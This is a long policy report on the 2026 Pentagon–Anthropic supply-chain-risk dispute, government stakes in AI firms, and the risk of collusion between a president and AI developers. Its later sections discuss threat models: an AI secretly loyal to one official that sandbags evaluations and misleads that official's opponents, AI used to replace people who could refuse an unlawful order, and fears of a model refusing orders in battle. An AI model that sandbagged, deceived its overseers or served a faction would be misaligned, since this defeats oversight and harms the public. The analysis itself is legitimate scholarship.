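Davidson warned that officials could demand models without safety limits, and within months the Pentagon made a milder demand of that kind. It wanted Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" contract clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's usage policy. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), that label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

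### The two exceptions

The dispute grew out of talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction for the department's staff and contractors, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

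From December, Amodei argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He gave a different reason for each ban. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI made possible things that existing law had not anticipated. For example, officials can often buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could use them to follow a whole city rather than the few people an analyst could follow. Improvements in AI could eventually make models reliable enough to remove the first objection, but they would strengthen the second.

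While the emails continued, Hegseth extended the demand to all of the department's AI suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. His memorandum of 9 January 2026 ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. In the relevant section, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The department still objected to a supplier having any say in military decisions. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

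### The last week of February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the second treated it as essential to them.

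Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation, but that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency on Truth Social to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation. He added that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from offering Claude to anyone.

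Agencies began to comply within hours. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letters that day.

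### Two statutes and two courts

There were two letters because Hegseth had used two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as Mondaq explains, and filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defence secretary | Heads of executive agencies |
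| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Congress wrote § 3252 because it feared that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military computers. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. He must first decide in writing that less intrusive measures would not work, and explain that decision to congressional committees. The statute does not let him bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier.

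The 2018 Act lets agencies exclude a supplier both as a main contractor and as a subcontractor. An agency normally must first notify the company and hear its reply, but it can act immediately when national security is urgently at stake, and Hegseth did so. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls the statute "rarely used".

### The California case

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. She wrote that the orders appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for protected speech. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers lawfully. On 3 April GSA restored Claude to its catalogue and other services.

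The Justice Department also retreated from much of Hegseth's threat. His post implied a broader ban, but according to Mondaq, the department's lawyers told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. Her constitutional findings depend on why the government acted. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for about two years, praised Claude and cleared the company for top-secret work. It raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the government should have given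 an American company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a security risk.

Lin decided that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. Michael had claimed in a declaration on 17 March that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest the evidence. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and warned only about future versions. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

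The procedure was also faulty. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one from Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin did reject one of Anthropic's arguments, holding that the company had not shown that the president lacked the power to issue his order.

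### The D.C. Circuit case

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, while American forces were fighting in Iran, it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm "to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. They still expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, so they scheduled an expedited hearing for 19 May.

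The same panel upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for it. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved statutory ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

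The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. It thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting. It held that the 2018 Act does not require a supplier to mean harm, so restrictions on Claude could make it a security risk even if Anthropic had imposed them with good motives.

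The two courts disagreed more about what each statute requires than about Anthropic's motives. The majority in Washington did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. It read the newer law as not requiring one. The text gives that reading some support, since the newer law refers to "any person" where § 3252 refers to "an adversary". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malicious intent. The text also supports her view, since the definitions in both laws begin with sabotage and malicious tampering.

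### Who should decide what a model may do?

The Pentagon's best argument holds even if Anthropic is not hostile. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that may forbid lawful uses has some control over public decisions, and another company could use that control for worse ends, such as protecting a politician it liked. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work.

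Claude would have remained in products that other contractors sold to the Pentagon even if the Pentagon had stopped buying it directly. Michael made this point to CNBC on 20 November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms barred weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers". He listed more bans than the two in the California record, and that record shows that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the others. Lin also noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention subcontractors, and that ordinary purchasing rules appeared to cover them.

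The argument about reliability has a similar weakness, because Anthropic could not enforce the two bans in Claude Gov. The risk is still real, since training can make any model refuse some requests. But the best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial Claude. Every major developer trains its models to refuse something, and if such training is enough for a designation, the Pentagon could exclude any of them.

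Anthropic's strongest argument is that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help replace Claude, and neither side disputed the department's right to choose its supplier. The designation added a penalty to that choice. Anthropic also had good reason to doubt that limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses was enough, because the executive branch decides first what the law permits, often in secret, and courts can take a long time to correct it. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide this case, even though the case was public and the court had agreed to expedite it.

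That argument supports clearer laws more than it supports vetoes by private companies. Congress could forbid the surveillance that worries Amodei, and that law would bind every supplier. Until it does, a developer's own limits are among the few that apply to lawful uses, and the government can avoid them by switching to a competitor.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The petition also says Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Anthropic warned that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply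 Risk Ban* (2026).

Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the administration told the court that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

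Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three reversals are weak grounds for a forecast without a count of the cases that the court declined to rehear. The court had not announced a decision by the end of November, so the § 4713 designation remained in force.

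### The replacement deals

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network, and claimed stronger safeguards than Anthropic's. In July it published principles covering its work for the department. They say that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The limits on surveillance and weapons closely resemble those for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic.

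The contract wording that OpenAI published after the announcement may explain why the Pentagon accepted the company's terms. It allowed all lawful uses and limited autonomous weapons where the law or the department's own policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its policy. Critics argued that such terms added little to existing law. Altman soon conceded that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans.

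Amodei, whose company had just lost its place to its competitor OpenAI, was harsher in his criticism. In the memo to staff that later leaked, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "straight up lies", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

OpenAI said it would keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances. If those systems work as described, OpenAI has more technical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The D.C. Circuit's concern about a model refusing orders in battle would then apply more strongly to OpenAI, the Pentagon's new supplier, than to Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded.

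xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline, according to Axios. Google was already supplying Gemini to GenAI.mil. Hegseth's January memorandum required the clause in AI contracts, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, so Google probably accepted the clause too. Some people who worked for the replacements disagreed with their employers' customer. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

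### Could other developers afford to refuse?

The case shows that the administration could not always count on AI developers to cooperate. Anthropic had won a Pentagon award in July 2025 and sold to civilian agencies at a nominal price, yet it rejected an ultimatum from the defence secretary. It then sued him and won one of its two cases.

Anthropic kept its own limits by refusing, but it could not stop the government from seeking the excluded uses elsewhere. The Pentagon had a replacement the same day, and it kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker quotes. Anthropic had not objected to most military work. Al Jazeera, as relayed by Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, reported that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás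 Maduro.

The opposite lesson is that the government punishes refusal, so other developers will learn to comply. The size of the penalty supports this. Public records showed only about $2 million committed under Anthropic's Pentagon award, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least a thousand times as much.

The effects spread beyond military work. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the measures. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. The associations had an interest in limiting the government's power over contractors, but their members also had to decide quickly whether to keep Claude in their products.

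Still, the punishment was much weaker than Hegseth had threatened. The government conceded in court that his ban on all commercial dealings never had a legal basis. By April the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is good at finding security flaws in software. In October the company signed a new agreement to sell to civilian agencies. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a public offering, according to Adevărul. A smaller developer without a model that the government wanted might not have recovered so well.

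Lin's findings suggest a narrower lesson for other companies, which is to disagree in private. She found that the Pentagon kept negotiating calmly over the two bans while it punished Anthropic for discussing them publicly. A developer that drew this lesson might still resist some demands, but only in confidential emails, or it might accept vague wording and hope the issue never arose. Congress and the press learned of the Pentagon's demand because Anthropic and the department argued about it in public. If the next developer stays quiet, Congress and the press may not learn what the government asked for or what the company agreed to.

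## Has the government moved towards owning or directing AI developers?

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have meant directing the company's work without owning any of it. The administration had already tried ownership in the chip industry, taking a 9.9% stake in Intel in August 2025. That month it also arranged to receive 15% of the revenue from certain chips that Nvidia and AMD sold in China. By the following summer, Trump was talking about public shares in AI developers.

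### Intel and the China chip sales

Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would own about a tenth of the company. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump said he had suggested the stake to Tan and Tan had agreed.

The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, using money it had already awarded to the company. Most of it came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provides grants and loans for American chip factories but does not mention taking shares in return. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis carried by Mint in October 2026, many of the administration's investments rest on untested legal authority. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

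Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. That was close to the peak value of the whole holding, before subtracting its cost. By October, Intel's share price had fallen and the stake was worth about $41 billion, a gain of about $32 billion over its cost.

The legal basis for the China payments was weaker. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the Commerce Department from charging for export licence applications. But Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to sue, had accepted the deal to get their licences. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

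In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and said the government would take 25%. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case reviews for these sales. The administration also put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, and those bound for China must enter the United States for testing. An import tariff avoids the ban on export taxes, at least in form. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) estimated the government's cut at 15% to 20%. The government now earns money from sales that it is supposed to block if they threaten national security.

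The Intel deal was the largest of many. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted federal stakes in 41 companies, and the Journal counted 43 deals, including warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. Most involve chips, minerals or quantum computing. At US Steel, the government received a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions but gives it no claim on the profits. The company's charter gives that veto to Trump, or someone he chooses, for as long as he is president. By contrast, the government can profit from its Intel stake but has little control over the company.

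### The proposals for AI developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed reports that his administration was considering stakes in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him describing a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible participants, though *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out".

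Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to households. The company had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" that April. CNBC reported that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. If so, the talks began before OpenAI's Pentagon award became public on 16 June 2025 and continued while the company asked the administration for tax credits and relief from state laws. There is no evidence that officials linked these matters, but the public could not consider whether they had, because it did not know about the talks.

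In July 2026 Altman reportedly suggested that OpenAI and other leading developers each give 5% of their shares to a government-run fund. Sources described the proposal as conceptual. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent on the left, had proposed that the government take 50%, and Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics.

In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the developers, but when asked why the government had not taken shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a government stake in the company.

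There is no public evidence that the federal government owned shares in any frontier AI developer by early December 2026. No such company appears among the holdings that CBS News or the Journal described. Any hidden stake in Anthropic would have to be small, because the company listed its shares in November and US securities rules require investors to disclose holdings above 5%.

The Fifth Amendment would also prevent the government from taking the shares without paying for them, and the president would need authority from Congress to force a sale. A donation would avoid these obstacles, but paying dividends from the Treasury would require Congress to appropriate the money. A developer could refuse to donate, although Tan's experience suggests it might feel pressure to agree.

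### Promises, promotion and pressure

The administration has meanwhile sought influence over developers without owning them. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (An executive order that day told agencies to adopt the new term where the law allowed.) Each company promised four layers of control:

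- technical monitoring of its models, including checks that they do not hack other systems;
- an internal team to make sure the monitoring works;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

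The companies choose their own auditors, who report to the companies' boards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no common testing method. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that lied about its controls, but it had that power before the Accord.

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). On 3 December the administration's AI task force, apparently the same body, met the signatories of the AI accord to set dates. They agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards by 31 January 2027. They also said they "will aim" to convene their board committees by then (CNA's *US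 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

Creating a task force does not give the president new powers over companies, because its members can act only through powers that Congress has already given to agencies or that the Constitution gives the president. Clayton's two jobs still create a conflict, because the intelligence agencies he oversees buy AI from some of the companies whose promises he is supposed to follow up on. At the December meeting, officials and companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries affecting cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They may be right, but the public would learn more from an assessment by someone who neither sells nor buys the models.

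"National champions" is a misleading label for the American AI companies. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department would give this status to more than two dozen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) uses "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign companies that supply the main hardware or the AI models in a package for their home country. The American companies belong to consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete set of chips, data tools, models, security and applications.

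Joining is voluntary. Commerce received 78 applications and chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A chosen consortium may get help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licences and referrals for federal finance, but the notice guarantees none of these and gives no immunity from antitrust law.

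The programme still gives officials considerable discretion. The commerce secretary decides which packages serve the national interest, without a fixed scoring formula, and must consult several departments, including the Pentagon. Anthropic could therefore need the goodwill of the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk. Applicants can also request federal support, such as the loan guarantees and equity investments listed in the notice, so a developer could ask the government to become a shareholder.

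| Measure | What companies do voluntarily | What the government can compel |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Set up controls, audits and board committees | Nothing under the Accord itself |
| Super Intelligence Force | Meet officials and agree on dates | Only what agencies could already require |
| AI exports programme | Apply for promotion and faster licensing | Compliance with existing export controls |
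| Early access to new models | Share models with officials 30 days before release | Nothing under Trump's 2026 order |

Early access could lead officials to ask a company to delay a release. No general law lets the executive branch stop a company from releasing a model in the United States, so the company could refuse. Officials could then threaten its contracts or try to use the Defense Production Act. A company might find it easier to accept the delay and describe it as its own decision.

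In November, Nvidia's board dismissed Jensen Huang as chief executive over alleged misconduct, then reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly after intense informal lobbying by the White House. Trump told CNBC that he "felt very strongly about it". The government owned no Nvidia shares, but Trump personally held tens of millions of dollars' worth. A White House spokesman told CBS News that outside institutions manage the president's investments and denied any conflict of interest.

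### Should the public own part of an AI developer?

Supporters argue that the public should share in the gains from AI. Trump says this would "make 'em rich", according to the headline of Hale (2026). Suppose five developers were each worth $1 trillion and each gave 5% to a fund. The fund would hold $250 billion. If it paid out 4% a year, each of the country's roughly 134 million households would receive about $75 a year. The developers would have to become many times more valuable for the payments to make a large difference to household finances.

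Many supporters of a public share have in mind a future in which AI replaces much human work and income moves from wages to the owners of AI companies. A public share would then return some of that income to people who had lost their jobs. But paying the money into the Treasury could make the government dependent on AI revenue, which Luke Drago compared to dependence on oil. A law that sent the payments directly to households would reduce this danger.

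A stake could also give the public more oversight if it came with the right to inspect a company's records or appoint a director. The Intel deal gave the government neither right. With an ordinary 5% shareholding, the government would learn little about how a developer trains its models and could not outvote the other owners.

The main objection to the government taking stakes in AI developers is that it already regulates them and buys from them. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that taking stakes gives the referee "a personal stake in the teams". If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, the February 2026 order to stop using Claude would have increased the value of its own investment. Courts would have had another reason to doubt the security justification, even if officials had never thought about the shares.

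Equal government stakes in every developer would remove the incentive to favour one over another. The government would still profit when the whole industry did, so it might be slower to impose costly safety rules. This effect is probably modest, because the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% claim on after-tax profits would raise its share to about 25%. A stake in only one company would distort decisions much more.

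### Which version would make collusion easier?

Officials and a developer would find it harder to collude if Congress created an independent fund that held equal, non-voting shares in every developer. Officials could not use the shares to reward a loyal company or replace a disobedient executive, and the fund would not help a president change how a model behaved. Outsiders could check the fund's accounts.

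Collusion between the president and an AI developer's leaders would be easier if the White House negotiated a golden share in the company, modelled on the one in US Steel. The president could then block the company's decisions without winning a shareholder vote. The company's leaders would have a legitimate reason to meet him privately and would depend on him for their plans, while he would have a reason to send them government work. Very few people would need to take part, so there would be few who could refuse. The president and the company's leaders would still need engineers willing to alter the models, or AI systems that could do that work instead.

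Informal influence carries some of the same risk and is harder to detect. Shareholdings appear in company filings, and congressional Democrats, who won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, have already asked for documents on several of the deals. A phone call about who should run a company may leave no record. Legal compulsion is harsher, but unlike an informal request, it produces an order that Congress can examine and the company can challenge, as Anthropic did in two courts.

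## Were the 2025 ties ordinary lobbying or a distinctive risk of collusion?

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a president who calls a company about who should run it is giving unwelcome advice or striking a secret bargain. Much more is known about the 2025 ties than about a call like that, but people still interpret them in two ways. Some think the AI developers treated Trump as rich companies treat any new president. Others think they were building a relationship that could one day help a president evade the people who could stop him.

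### The case for ordinary lobbying

Companies court every new administration. AT&T gave more than twice as much to Obama's inauguration in 2013 as to Trump's in 2017, and Altman and Amodei both sat on the AI safety board that Biden created. Companies courted Trump more lavishly in 2025, but he openly enjoyed it, and companies adapt their approach to each president.

The deals were also public, and people who plan to hold power unlawfully have little reason to publicize their deals. The Pentagon named all four winners of its awards and gave the maximum value, GSA published the price of every chatbot, and Trump announced Stargate in front of reporters.

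Suppliers also competed. HigherGov lists OpenAI's Pentagon award as open to all bidders, and three rivals received awards with the same ceiling. The civilian discount programme covered all five developers. In a GSA release of September 2026, Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing service, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. Most software companies offer free trials for the same reason.

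Breaking Defense calculated that even the full $200 million contract ceiling came to only 2% of the annual recurring revenue OpenAI claimed at the time.

Ordinary lobbying also explains the companies' failures. They wanted cheap power, federal customers and weaker rules, and they got some of these. A government colluding with them would probably not have imposed tariffs that made their data centres more expensive, and its AI adviser would probably not have ruled out a bailout the day after an OpenAI executive mentioned a federal guarantee. Ordinary lobbying should be the starting explanation because it doesn't require a secret plan.

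### Cloud contracts, dollar-a-year men and arms makers

The Pentagon's AI awards closely resembled a purchase it made under Biden. In December 2022 it gave cloud-computing contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion, according to AFP's *Pentagon awards $9 bn in cloud computing deals to four firms* (2022). HSToday reported that the Pentagon committed no money when it signed the cloud contracts and would pay only as it placed orders. The AI developers, by contrast, each got $2 million.

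The Pentagon first gave its cloud contract to Microsoft alone. Amazon, which had a motive to complain and enough money to sue, took the case to court, claiming that Trump was biased against it. *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) describes how accusations of politicisation and a long legal battle led the military to start again. Using four suppliers leaves officials less room for favouritism than using one, which counts in favour of how the Pentagon structured the AI awards.

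Industry was much closer to government during the Second World War than in 2025. Time's *Draft on Business* reports that William Knudsen took leave from the presidency of General Motors to work on production for the national defence commission, and that the president of the steel industry's trade association advised it on steel. Time also reported that the government paid many such executives a symbolic dollar a year while their companies kept paying them. This payment avoided the ban on accepting free services, much as GSA's nominal chatbot prices did.

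The arrangement had critics at the time. Senator Harry Truman warned against giving out defence contracts "on the basis of friendship or political affiliation", according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. The Senate unanimously approved his investigation in March 1941, although he belonged to the president's party. *The Pain and the Necessity* in Time reported that an official, Robert Guthrie, resigned from the War Production Board the next year, complaining that its dollar-a-year men were slowing the war effort. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, told Truman's committee that he needed these men for their knowledge of business and that the committee was frightening them away, according to a photograph caption at the Truman Library.

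The closest parallels in 2025 to the wartime executives were Musk, who ran xAI while cutting federal agencies, and Sacks, who kept his investment firm while advising on AI. The wartime executives had conflicts of interest at least as serious, and some executives influenced the output of whole industries. Critics said they favoured big business, but the country still held its elections on time.

Arms makers are a peacetime comparison. Lockheed Martin makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government, while the ceiling on OpenAI's Pentagon contract was a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue. Lockheed also hires former military officers and gave to the inaugurations of both Trump and Biden. Critics accuse such companies of inflating defence budgets, but few suspect them of helping a president to stay in office unlawfully.

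### What these comparisons miss

The small sums are evidence against bribery but poor evidence about dependence, because the armed forces used Claude in a war even though public records show little spending on it. Spending was also likely to grow. Washington Technology noted that the Pentagon's budget request sought billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems, including drones that fly alongside fighter jets.

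The more important difference is the product. The central argument about AI-enabled coups is that a ruler could use AI to replace the people who might refuse him. Guthrie could resign, and his complaint reached a Senate committee. An AI agent doing his job would object only if its developer had trained it to, and it could tell a senator only if someone let it. Fighter jets and cloud servers don't replace such people, because pilots still fly the jets and officials still decide what to do with the files.

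At each developer, a small group of staff and executives also shapes how a model behaves by choosing its training goals and standing instructions. A change to these can reach every customer at once, as it did when Grok began praising Hitler. Unlike a jet, a model may be disposed to obey one official rather than another, even if nobody chose that deliberately.

Buyers cannot easily inspect these dispositions, because nobody can simply read a model's billions of weights and no test of its answers covers every situation. Davidson and colleagues warn that a secretly loyal system could deliberately underperform in evaluations and give misleading advice to its master's opponents. They add that a check at purchase could come too late if the developer's internal systems had been disloyal for years and had helped build the product.

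Federal buyers had modest inspection practices to build on. The GAO recommended that four agencies, including the Pentagon and GSA, require their officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and all four agreed.

This argument only partly applies to the systems of 2025, because people still gave and carried out the orders. The lobbying explanation fits the companies' sales that year much better than it would fit sales of autonomous agents with authority over people.

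### A secret precedent: the telephone companies and the NSA

A better precedent for hidden cooperation is the surveillance programme that President George W. Bush secretly authorised on 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It allowed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some communications in the United States without the usual court orders. The agency needed help from the companies that owned the cables and switches. The NSA's inspector general described how it got that help in a 2009 working draft that later leaked and that identifies the companies only by letter.

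Companies A and B contacted the NSA after the attacks, before the president had signed an order, and asked, "what can we do to help?" Company B offered domestic calling records, but the agency had no authority to accept them and suggested the company try the FBI. Within days of the president's order, NSA staff met separately with Companies A, B and C, and each agreed to cooperate. Together they gave the agency access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the country.

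The agency told companies that taking part was voluntary, and some stayed out:

- Company D, an internet provider, gave minimal help and stopped in 2003.
- Company E's chief executive agreed to supply call records to protect the 2002 Winter Olympics, but its top lawyer eventually decided against it.
- Company F's chief executive also agreed, but the company did not take part because it feared legal liability.
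- Company G's lawyer wanted outside advice. The agency dropped the request, judging that the risk of telling more people outweighed what the company could offer.

Four of the seven companies therefore gave little or nothing, but the programme carried on without them because the agency needed only the largest companies. Having several suppliers didn't expose the programme either, since the three main partners were officially unaware that the others had agreed. The public learned of it from The New York Times in December 2005. Until then, only two successive chief judges of the surveillance court and one law clerk had been briefed.

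Refusals by government officials achieved more. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the law prohibited one part of the programme, the bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who contacted whom). The White House counsel signed the renewal in place of the attorney general, and Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, continued the programme. Senior officials prepared to resign, and eight days after the renewal Bush withdrew permission for the metadata collection. In July the surveillance court approved much the same collection, but specified which data links the NSA could collect from and limited who could see the results.

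The programme differed from the collusion AI safety researchers fear. It bypassed a court, but its declared target was terrorism, Hayden briefed members of Congress, and there is no evidence that Bush used it to stay in power. It does show that an administration and several large companies could hide a legally doubtful arrangement from the public for four years, using technology far less capable than AI. AI would make such secrecy more dangerous by taking over the work of people who might object, as lawyers did in 2004.

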